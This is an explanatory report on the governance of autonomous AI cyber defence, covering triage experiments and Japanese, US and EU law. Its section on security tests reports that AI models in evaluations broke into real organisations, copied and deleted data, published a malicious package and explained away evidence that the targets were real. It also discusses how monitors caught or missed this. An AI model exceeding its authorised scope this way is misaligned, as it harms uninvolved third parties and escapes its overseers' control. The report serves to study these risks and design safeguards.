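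The evidence on alerts is similar. Canale's November simulation had 200 employees, 343 devices and about 415,000 recorded events a day. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. Results improved when a fixed rule sent every high-risk alert straight to an analyst and left the model to classify the rest. Using Google's Gemini 4, the whole system found 61% of attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it received.

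That is a good result for pre-set limits, but it is fragile. On three new simulated worlds, the system found 57% of attacks and the model dismissed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of the kinds that Canale had held back while tuning it, so the defence would be weakest against an attacker who tries something new.

In January 2026, Barnes let four AI models, since replaced by newer ones, act on 40 simulated incidents each. Depending on the model, they took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. When they acted, they always identified the real threat, but they also cut off uninvolved machines or users. They looked at trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them, and Barnes did not compare the models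 with human analysts. Current models may well show more restraint, but deployers should test this before giving them containment tools.

Most products in use are designed more cautiously than the systems in these experiments. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. Most systems in critical infrastructure follow predefined rules under human supervision, with some room to adapt. Security software routinely blocks malicious files and traffic without approval, whereas tools that write patches usually send them to a person for review. This division roughly matches the ranking by reversibility, probably because deployers learned from experience which mistakes did serious damage.

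### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026 AI companies discovered that models in their own security tests had attacked real organisations. The models were playing the attacker, so these were not failures of a defensive product. But the limits the companies relied on, which failed to prevent the attacks, were the same kind that a deployer would set for a defensive agent.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed the first three cases. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and a piece of secret information to find on another machine. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models reached real organisations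 and treated them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It missed a fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic described all four in an assessment on 9 September:

| Model | What happened | Did it stop? |
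|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | No, although its reasoning recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, which 15 real systems installed | No, its reasoning kept returning to the idea of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Yes, once it concluded that they were real |
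| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | It had tried to abandon the task but had no way to do so |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it thought instead that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

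In these incidents, the instructions described the environment falsely, placed almost no restrictions on the models and never listed the systems in scope. Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept the models off the internet. A network connection that could reach only the test machines would have been a better safeguard, because it works whatever the model concludes about its situation. Deployers of defensive agents can likewise enforce pre-set limits by withholding the passwords and network routes an agent would need to exceed them.

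The early Opus 4.6 case suggests that agents also need a permitted way to give up and call a person when they cannot finish a task within their limits. Without one, their only remaining options may be harmful.

Some kinds of monitoring would have helped. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it, too, to classify the systems as simulated. Logs help only if somebody reads them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had kept the transcript of the January incident for about seven months before it identified the incident.

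In the Mythos 5 case, the software library's security system automatically removed the package about an hour after it appeared. But one of the 15 systems that had installed it was a security company's automatic malware scanner, through which the model gained access to the company's other systems. Defensive systems that handle hostile material need limits on what they can access.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off the safeguards that come with its public models. These points are fair for an agent that resets passwords, but less reassuring for active cyber defence, where the deployer does tell the agent to attack and a company that shares a name or a server with the real target could easily become the victim.

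Other developers had similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model got onto the internet through a configuration error, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape its test environment. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like the others and promised a full account. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, which Irregular had also run.

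Misconfiguration cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate test in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given it internet access.

### The argument over approval

The Cipher Brief essay argues that waiting for approval gives attackers an advantage. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first known use in an attack. That average fell below a month in 2025, and in 2026 it fell below a week and then below a day. If an attacker's AI can exploit a published flaw within hours, a patch that waits two days for a reviewer arrives too late. Attacks also proceed faster once they start. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal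 credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker's agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours, solving technical problems without an operator.

These figures support automatic defence less strongly than they seem to. The Zero Day Clock's average covers only flaws that somebody has exploited, and many flaws are never exploited. Six hours is also plenty of time for an analyst on duty to respond. The essay also accepts that people should keep deciding routine cases.

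A simple model shows when approval is worth the wait. Suppose an alert has a probability $p$ of being a real attack. Waiting for approval adds damage $L$ if the attack is real, and acting at once does damage $C$ if it is not. If reviewers catch every mistake, acting at once is cheaper when

$$pL > (1-p)C$$

If seven alerts in eight are real, for example, $p$ is 0.875, and the agent should act at once when the damage from delay is more than a seventh of the damage from a mistake. Isolating a laptop by mistake might lose an employee an hour of work, while a delay could lose the hospital its patient records, so the agent should clearly isolate the laptop automatically. Shutting down the controller of a chemical plant by mistake could injure people, so the agent should wait five minutes for an engineer unless the delay would do more than a seventh as much harm as a mistaken shutdown. Attackers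 can also stage false alarms, which lowers $p$ and makes immediate action harder to justify.

This reasoning supports the reply that approval should depend on reversibility. A reversible action has a small $C$, so it is rarely worth waiting for approval. It can also give people time to review an irreversible one. When somebody publishes a dangerous flaw, an agent can immediately block outside access to the vulnerable program while a person reviews the patch. The hospital loses a service for an hour or two, but it doesn't have to choose between installing an untested patch and leaving the program exposed.

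One weakness of this reply is that reviewers miss some mistakes. A tired analyst who approves 200 recommendations a night mostly adds delay. Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo reduces the number of requests and gives the analyst a better chance to think about each one.

### The Balsillie paper's four principles

Yazdinejad and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into four principles for critical infrastructure. They start from what they call the governance latency gap. Most rules assume that a person decides, but safe operation may require a system to act before any person could. They propose making the decisions earlier and writing them into the system.

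The first principle is bounded autonomy. Operators would document an "autonomy envelope" listing what the agent may do by itself, such as isolating part of a network or limiting traffic, and what it may not touch without emergency authority, such as the safety logic of an industrial controller. Automatic measures would expire unless a person renewed them. If sensors failed or confidence fell, the system would switch to a safe mode chosen in advance.

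The second principle sets thresholds for calling a person. The system escalates if

$$t > T \;\text{ or }\; c < \tau_C \;\text{ or }\; r > \tau_R \;\text{ or }\; x > \tau_X$$

where $t$ is elapsed time, $c$ is confidence in the assessment, $r$ is estimated risk and $x$ is the effect on outsiders. $T$ and the three $\tau$ terms are limits that operators and regulators would set. After crossing one of them, the system must either request authorisation or continue with reduced powers. The second option matters for an organisation with nobody on duty at night.

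The third principle is auditability. Protected logs would link each event to the evidence, the assessment and the action, and record which versions of the model and its rules were running, so that an outside investigator could reconstruct the decision. The fourth principle is that operators whose systems are connected across a border should agree in advance on acceptable automatic actions and notify one another when a response might affect a neighbour.

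The envelope is the most useful of these ideas because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The thresholds are less dependable because a model that is confidently wrong will not register the low confidence that should make it escalate. The Mythos 5 incident also shows how a model can explain away evidence that it has gone too far. Elapsed time and effects on outsiders are safer triggers, since ordinary software can measure time or recognise an address outside the network. The paper's scenario of an attack on a power grid is hypothetical, and the paper proposes neither numerical values for the limits nor a penalty for an operator who sets them carelessly.

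### Official guidance and whether it binds anyone

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). In a passage quoted by TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. TechInformed reports that they also warn against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and recommend starting with low-risk tasks.

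This advice is good for defensive agents but hard to follow completely. A security agent needs wide access to detect an attack that crosses several systems, and it is most useful on the most important systems. A deployer can reconcile the advice with these needs by letting the agent read widely while restricting the commands it may issue. However, even read access exposes sensitive records to a model that an attacker may be trying to manipulate.

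The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two frameworks that many organisations follow, one for managing AI risks and one for cybersecurity. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that neither fits an agent that acts alone. The AI framework assumes that investigators can trace an action to someone who decided on it at the time, and the cybersecurity framework assumes that operators coordinate a response step by step. They find the same gap in the G7 and OECD principles, which include oversight and accountability but do not specify which actions need approval or what a log must contain.

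None of these documents by itself binds private companies. The agencies' guidance is advice, NIST's frameworks are voluntary for companies, and the Balsillie principles are an academic proposal. They can become enforceable indirectly, for example when a hospital's contract requires its security supplier to follow them or an insurer makes them a condition of cover. Binding duties would otherwise have to come from legislation such as the EU's AI Act.

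No specific federal rules covered the tests that went wrong, either. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigured test environments "unacceptable" and urged the government to establish testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. Anthropic disclosed its four incidents voluntarily, and found the first three only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

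## Japan's law on active cyber defence

Japan has binding rules for active cyber defence, the type of cyber defence most dangerous to outsiders. Since 1 October 2026, its police and its military, the Self-Defense Forces, have had the power to enter and disable a computer that attackers are using, even if it is in another country. An independent commission normally has to approve the operation first.

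Parliament passed the legislation as two acts on 16 May 2025. The first requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks and lets the government collect communications data. The second amends the laws on the police and the Self-Defense Forces to give them their new powers. The National Cybersecurity Office's explanation of the acts, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), traces them to the National Security Strategy of 2022, which called for stopping serious cyberattacks in advance, even those that fall short of an armed attack.

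The office notes that 99.4% of the attack traffic that police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. These addresses are weak evidence of where the attackers are, because attackers usually work through a chain of hijacked computers and the victim sees only the last one. But the figure shows that a power limited to computers in Japan would achieve little.

### What data the government may collect

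The rules on communications data take effect last, on 22 November 2027, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026). The government will then be able to collect traffic with or without the agreement of the company using the connection.

A power company, for example, can agree to share its traffic with the government, which analyses the traffic that arrives from abroad and sends the company the results it needs to protect itself. If the government proposes such an agreement, the company must negotiate unless it has a good reason not to, but it does not have to sign. The people who send traffic to the company have no say in the agreement. They may never learn of it, as the software developer Jxck (2026) points out in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*.

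Without an agreement, the prime minister needs the commission's approval to have traffic copied from a telecommunications facility. There must be grounds to suspect that the facility carries traffic linked to an attack, and other ways of investigating must be extremely difficult. This power covers traffic entering or leaving Japan, and traffic between other countries that passes through Japan. The second category is large because most transpacific traffic takes this route.

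Traffic that stays within Japan is exempt from monitoring. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) listed domestic communications among those to be monitored, but the official explanation does not support this. *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026) reported in November that the government was considering ending the exemption.

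Before officials can read any of the data the government collects, software must pick out "mechanical information" relevant to an attack, such as internet addresses and commands sent to a computer, and immediately delete everything else, including the text and subject lines of emails. The act requires this selection to happen automatically, without any person learning the contents, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications and an official would intrude on that secrecy by reading messages to decide which to discard.

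### When police and the military may disable a computer

The government's bill for the second act, *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, gives the power to police officers whom the head of the National Police Agency has designated for their knowledge and ability. An officer may act after finding traffic or files that attackers are using, or seem to be using, if the need is urgent because leaving the computer alone could cause grave harm to life, health or property.

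The officer can order the computer's administrator to remove the malicious files or can remove them directly over the network. The National Cybersecurity Office describes the second option in three steps. The officer logs in remotely by exploiting a weakness in the computer, which may be the one the attacker used. The officer then examines the installed programs to find those used in the attack, and stops or deletes them or changes the settings to lock the attacker out. The act permits only measures ordinarily necessary to prevent the harm, so destroying the whole machine would be hard to justify.

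The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to work jointly with the police against a cyberattack. The attack must come from abroad, be exceptionally organised and planned, and threaten an important computer, such as one that runs critical infrastructure. It must also be likely to cause disruption that seriously endangers national security. The military's special skills or information must be indispensable, and the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, must request or consent to the military's involvement. The order specifies the attack, the computers to protect, the measures and their duration. Separately, members of the Self-Defense Forces can use the same powers as the police to protect the military's own computers and, on request, those of American forces in Japan.

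The prime minister appoints the independent commission's chair and four members with the consent of both houses of parliament. The commission must report to parliament and publish a summary. The lower house amended the first act to require that these reports include how often the police and the military sought approval, how often they received it, and how often they acted first and notified the commission later. Parliament can use these figures to see whether the emergency exception has become routine, but not to check whether an operation disabled the right computer.

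There is no publicly confirmed use of the power so far. On 26 October 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers that the government would choose from all its options, including disabling computers, to respond to attacks it had investigated, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026). The internet company GMO had publicly asked the government to use the power after GMO suffered an attack. Jxck explains that the law has no procedure for such requests, so a company reports the crime and the police decide how to respond. Jxck adds that the government does not announce operations, so the lack of reports does not prove that none has taken place.

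### A server in a third country

Suppose hackers working for country B attack a Japanese power company through a server belonging to a hotel in country C. The Japanese government does not yet know who they work for.

The power company must report the attack "promptly" to its ministry and the prime minister. The rules set no number of hours for this first report. On 6 November Takaichi asked for the news to arrive within a few hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. The Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates these operations, then has the police handle the case without the military. The remaining steps are as follows:

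| Step | Who is responsible | When can officials skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Establish that the server is part of an attack, the danger is grave and the need is urgent | A designated officer of the National Police Agency | Never |
| Consider whether international law permits the operation | The foreign minister, whom the police must consult | Only if there are reasonable grounds to think the server is in Japan |
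| Approve the operation | The commission | When there is no time, with prompt notice afterwards |
| Enter the server and disable the malicious program | The officer, under the command of the agency's head | Never |
| Inform the hotel | The officer | When this would hinder prevention, or nobody can locate the server's administrator |
| Check an operation that went ahead without approval | The commission, which can recommend corrective measures | When the commission approved it beforehand |

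The emergency exception waives only the commission's approval. It applies when, for instance, the server is already sending traffic that could seriously disrupt an important computer, which would be true of most attacks on a power company. The police must still consult the foreign minister before acting on a server abroad, and the law's text sets no deadline for a reply. In the ordinary procedure, the police must attach the result of that consultation to their request, so the commission cannot approve the operation while the foreign minister is still considering it.

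These steps are too slow to stop an intruder who can move to a second computer in 29 minutes, the average that CrowdStrike reported for 2025. They may still be fast enough to disable the server behind a longer campaign. If approval takes $A$ hours, and attackers abandon servers at random after an average of $L$ hours, the probability that they are still using the server when the officer enters it is

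$$e^{-A/L}$$

If approval takes four hours, the probability that attackers are still using a server when approval arrives is 99% if they keep servers for an average of 30 days. It falls to 37% if they keep them for an average of four hours, and to 2% if the average is one hour. The procedure therefore suits slow campaigns like that of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that used hijacked routers to prepare attacks on American infrastructure, but not attacks in which AI agents change servers every hour.

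This limitation matters less than it would for missile defence, because the power company can block the server's traffic on its own network while officials decide whether to enter the server. But the attackers can switch to another server, and a company cannot block an attack it has not detected.

### If software chose the server

The articles on police and military powers do not mention automation, either to permit or to forbid it. But their wording implies that a person decides, because they give these powers to a designated officer who has recognised an attack and found an urgent need to act.

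This still allows software to carry out a decision. If an officer has identified 200 infected routers and the commission has approved the operation, a program could delete the malware from each one. The officer would be using the program as a tool, as a police officer uses a remote-controlled robot to disarm a bomb.

A program that found a new server abroad and disabled it within seconds would be much harder to justify. No officer would have judged the danger, and the police would not have consulted the foreign minister about that server. The government might argue that it had settled these matters in advance by defining a class of targets. This argument has some basis, because the text does not specify how detailed the consultation must be, but accepting it would replace a check on each operation with a check on a policy. If parliament wants to allow such advance approval, it should do so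 explicitly and limit the targets, the actions and the duration of each approval.

Yuichiro Tamaki, leader of the opposition Democratic Party for the People, thinks the law may already be obsolete. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026) reports that he admitted giving no thought to frontier AI when his party drafted its own bill in 2024. He now expects AI to fight AI at high speed, and wants rules that would let Japan's government and companies use models for defence without the usual safety restrictions, but he warned that removing restrictions carelessly would create new crimes. Unrestricted models might help defenders find weaknesses sooner, but they would not speed up the foreign minister's decision.

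In her 6 November order to consider amending the law, Takaichi also cited the speed of AI-era attacks. She asked for better intelligence and faster reporting, and did not propose letting software act alone. Her priorities are sensible because officials cannot disable a server they have not found, and the law's main source of data on foreign servers will not be available until late 2027.

### What international law requires

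The foreign minister also has to consider international law, starting with sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, including the computers there. States disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyber operations. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that current international law does not specifically ban violating sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond its ban on intervention. France's position in 2019 was that merely penetrating French government systems can breach its sovereignty. Deleting malware from the hotel's server could therefore be unlawful under France's view even if it is lawful under Britain's.

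In *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a paper for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, Yamaguchi (2025) accepts that states with a broad view of sovereignty may regard Japan's operations as violations. The government plans to rely on legal justifications where an operation would otherwise breach sovereignty.

The ban on intervention is narrower. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that unlawful intervention involves coercing a state on matters it may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Cleaning the hotel's server does not coerce country C, but shutting down part of its banking system to make it expel the hackers probably would. Software can measure how many computers an operation would affect, but whether the operation is protective or coercive also depends on the government's purpose.

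Even if Japan breached a rule, it might be able to justify the breach as a countermeasure, which is a normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures must target the responsible state, be proportionate to the injury and not involve force. Japan would therefore have to show that country B was legally responsible for the hackers' actions, which requires technical evidence and a legal judgement about the hackers' relationship with its government.

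In this example, even strong evidence against country B would not be enough, because the server is in country C and a countermeasure against B does not excuse a breach of C's rights. Japan would need to show that C had itself broken a duty, perhaps by knowingly allowing the attack to continue. States disagree about whether such a duty binds them in cyberspace and whether a victim must warn the responsible state before taking countermeasures. They also disagree about whether other states may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf, a position Estonia has supported and France has rejected.

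The plea of necessity fits the example better because Japan would not have to identify the attacker or prove that C did anything wrong. But the operation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of C. Japan also cannot use the plea if it contributed to the danger. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, the International Court of Justice held that necessity is available only in exceptional cases, and that the state invoking it is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

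These conditions are hard for a program to check. Entering the server is not the only way to protect the power company if the company can block the server's traffic, or if C's police would disconnect the server after a telephone call. The program would need to know whether the police were likely to cooperate and what else depends on the server. The hotel could manage without online bookings for a day, but if the server also handled emergency calls, disabling it might damage an essential interest of C.

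Imminence is difficult to judge for attacks like those of Volt Typhoon, where malware may sit idle in a power company's network for months. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers on cyber operations, treats a danger as imminent if the last opportunity to prevent it is about to pass. This interpretation helps defenders, but a government could use it to justify almost any early strike by claiming that it might not get another chance.

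The Japanese act sets a lower threshold than necessity does under international law. It allows a police officer to act when there is an urgent need to prevent grave harm to property, whereas necessity requires a danger to an essential interest and no alternative. An operation could therefore comply with Japanese law and still violate international law. This is a good reason to keep the foreign minister's role even in an emergency, since a later review by the commission cannot undo a breach of another state's rights.

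Yamaguchi recommends planning graduated responses to different kinds of attack, testing operations in advance to confine their effects, and disclosing enough to persuade other countries that the operations were justified. The plans and tests would let people decide faster without handing the decision to software. Disclosure conflicts with the secrecy that Jxck describes, though the government could publish its reasons some months later, when attackers would learn little from them.

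The hotel has less protection than country C. The articles on police powers provide no compensation if the officer damages an innocent business's data. Japan's State Redress Act allows claims for unlawful acts by officials, but a foreigner can use it only if their country gives Japanese citizens a similar right. The law of state responsibility leaves open whether Japan should compensate C for losses when Japan relies on necessity, and any such claim would belong to C rather than the hotel.

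### Counter-hacking in the United States

American law separates companies, the police and the military more sharply. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information or cause damage by accessing other people's computers without authorisation. It has no exception for victims who hack back. An American power company that entered the hotel's server to delete malware would risk prosecution, whether an employee did it by hand or a cyber defence agent did it automatically. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given some companies a defence against prosecution, but neither passed.

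The ban is sensible, though it can seem unfair to a company under attack. A company can easily mistake an intermediate server for the attacker's own. It also has no authority to make legal claims for its government and knows little about the diplomatic consequences. Japan also reserves the power for the state.

The US act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by government agencies. The FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to clean infected computers in the United States. Since 2016, federal court rules have allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, which makes it practical to deal with a large botnet (a network of hijacked machines).

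The FBI used such a warrant against Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked routers. The Justice Department announced in January 2024 that the bureau had deleted malware from hundreds of American routers and cut their connection to the botnet. Engineers had first tested the method extensively on the relevant models. Owners could reverse the blocking measures by restarting their routers, but this left them open to reinfection.

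That operation shows how prior approval can coexist with automation. The judge authorised it for hundreds of routers at once, so no one had to seek permission for each, but the warrant limited it to a particular purpose and kind of target. Japan's commission could use similar limits for a botnet. The comparison is limited in an important way, however, because the routers were in the United States and the FBI did not have to justify entering another country's territory.

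American military operations abroad do not need a judge's approval. In the defence act for 2019, Congress authorised proportionate action in foreign cyberspace against "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaigns of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The defence secretary must notify the armed services committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations. The detailed presidential rules, including a 2018 directive known as NSPM-13, are classified, so the public cannot tell whether current rules require a person to approve each target. Press reports said the 2018 directive made it easier to delegate approval to the Pentagon.

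Japan's law normally requires approval from outside the chain of command. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities. Senator Gillibrand's bill would fill part of this gap, but neither the bill nor the existing notices to Congress would require such outside approval.

### The MonsterMind allegation

In a 2014 Wired profile by James Bamford, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), alleged that the agency was developing a programme called MonsterMind. He said it would detect the start of a foreign cyberattack in internet traffic, block the attack and strike back without human involvement. The NSA has not publicly confirmed the allegation, and no published document establishes that the programme could strike back or that the agency ever used it.

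Snowden's objections apply to any such system, whether or not MonsterMind existed. He argued that such a system would have to analyse almost all private traffic entering the United States, and that attackers could disguise the source of an attack by routing their traffic through another country. An attacker in China, for example, could make an attack appear to come from Russia and cause the system to strike a Russian hospital.

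An attacker can trick a firewall into blocking an innocent address, but an administrator can undo the block. An attacker who tricks an automatic counter-strike system can choose its victim. If the attacker tricked a US system into damaging a Russian hospital, the Russian government might see only the damage and retaliate before the US government could explain the error.

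## The European Union's AI Act and its exclusions

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, sets binding rules on testing, logs and human oversight for the riskiest AI systems. These rules would suit many autonomous defensive systems, but two exclusions exempt most of them. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and software used solely for cybersecurity is meant to be exempt from its rules on critical infrastructure.

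The Act also excludes software that is not AI. The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, for example by learning from data, rather than only following rules that people wrote. A firewall with fixed rules is therefore outside the Act, even if it causes serious damage.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

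The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists some of these by use, such as hiring, policing or the safety of the electricity supply. Others are part of products that separate EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life. It must identify how the system could cause harm, including through foreseeable misuse, reduce those risks, and test the system against metrics it chose beforehand. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit, just as the Pentagon's directive sets none for mistaken shots.

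The system must also be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions. A single average can mislead a buyer, so a hospital considering Canale's alert system would need to know that it did far worse on the kinds of attack held back during tuning than it did overall, and would need both figures. Robustness includes resisting manipulation, such as the instructions Barnes planted in the evidence that his agents read.

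High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is short. Anthropic identified its January 2026 incident about seven months after it happened. By then, a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a "safe state". The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

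Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Oversight of other systems must suit their risks, degree of autonomy and setting. A system that protects a power grid could therefore act within milliseconds while a person watches.

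This flexibility is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the Pentagon's exemption for supervised weapons, because the Act sets no minimum time for a person to intervene. A stop button is also more complicated for a defensive system than for a factory robot. If an operator halts a cyber defence agent during an attack, someone must have decided beforehand whether its blocks stay in place, because removing them could let the attacker back in and keeping them could leave a control room without data.

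Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hawley's study of Patriot shows why training matters. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ended the next morning might not count as irreversible, so providers might not have to report it under the AI Act unless it also seriously harmed people, property or the environment. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

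### Why most of these duties do not apply yet

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Legislators gave the lack of technical standards as one reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Providers can comply without a standard, but those that follow one are presumed to have met the law, and small companies would find it costly to comply without that presumption.

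The treatment of older systems is harder to defend. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the amended Act sets no deadline for a private grid operator's system. Companies update security software constantly, so how long a system stays exempt depends largely on which updates regulators treat as significant design changes.

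### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as anyone, whether an army or a private contractor, sells or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes, but the legal text also exempts an army's use of an ordinary civilian product for defence.

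*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the legislators' reasons for the exclusions. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The legislators considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI, including AI used with lethal force.

That second reason makes sense for a missile battery, since the law of war already governs attacks and the UN talks may add to it. It is much weaker for an army's cyber defence agent, which those talks largely do not cover. If the agent only isolates the army's own computers in peacetime, international law has almost no rules on its testing or logs.

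Critics object mainly to the exclusion for national security. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court had confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, so EU law still applied where a state imposed duties on private companies. The AI Act extends the exception to private companies. Civil society groups fear that the lack of a common definition of national security will help governments use the exception to deploy intrusive AI in areas such as border management.

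The definition of national security also matters for cyber defence, because a cyberattack can threaten both national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which it covers. The court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is, but a company selling an agent cannot know what kind of attacker the agent will face. The national security exclusion applies only to systems used "exclusively" for that purpose, so a grid operator whose agent blocks both foreign military hackers and ordinary criminals could hardly qualify for it.

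Vogiatzoglou also thinks the exclusion may matter less than its critics fear. A company that sells to both intelligence agencies and police must either comply with the Act or build two versions, and a version built only for national security may not be profitable. The argument is less convincing for armies, which often pay for their own versions.

### The cybersecurity exclusion

Annex III covers AI in the electricity supply only if it is a safety component. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, safety components directly protect people, property or the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in data centres. Components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify.

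The recital gives no separate reason for leaving out cybersecurity. One likely reason is that most security software protects data, and its mistakes rarely injure anyone. Other EU laws also cover cybersecurity, and classifying every malware scanner as high-risk would burden developers for little gain in safety. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the Commission clearly distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components.

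The distinction is harder to apply than that suggests. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these examples, among others, alongside its draft guidelines:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Software that monitors a grid's communications for cyberattacks, alerts staff and is separate from the grid's controls | No |
| Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
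| Software that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site's perimeter | Yes |

The second and third examples are difficult to tell apart, since in both the software finds anomalies and a person decides what to do. As the fourth example shows, a system that keeps physical intruders away from a power station is high-risk, while one that keeps hackers out of its network may not be, even though either kind of intruder could black out a city.

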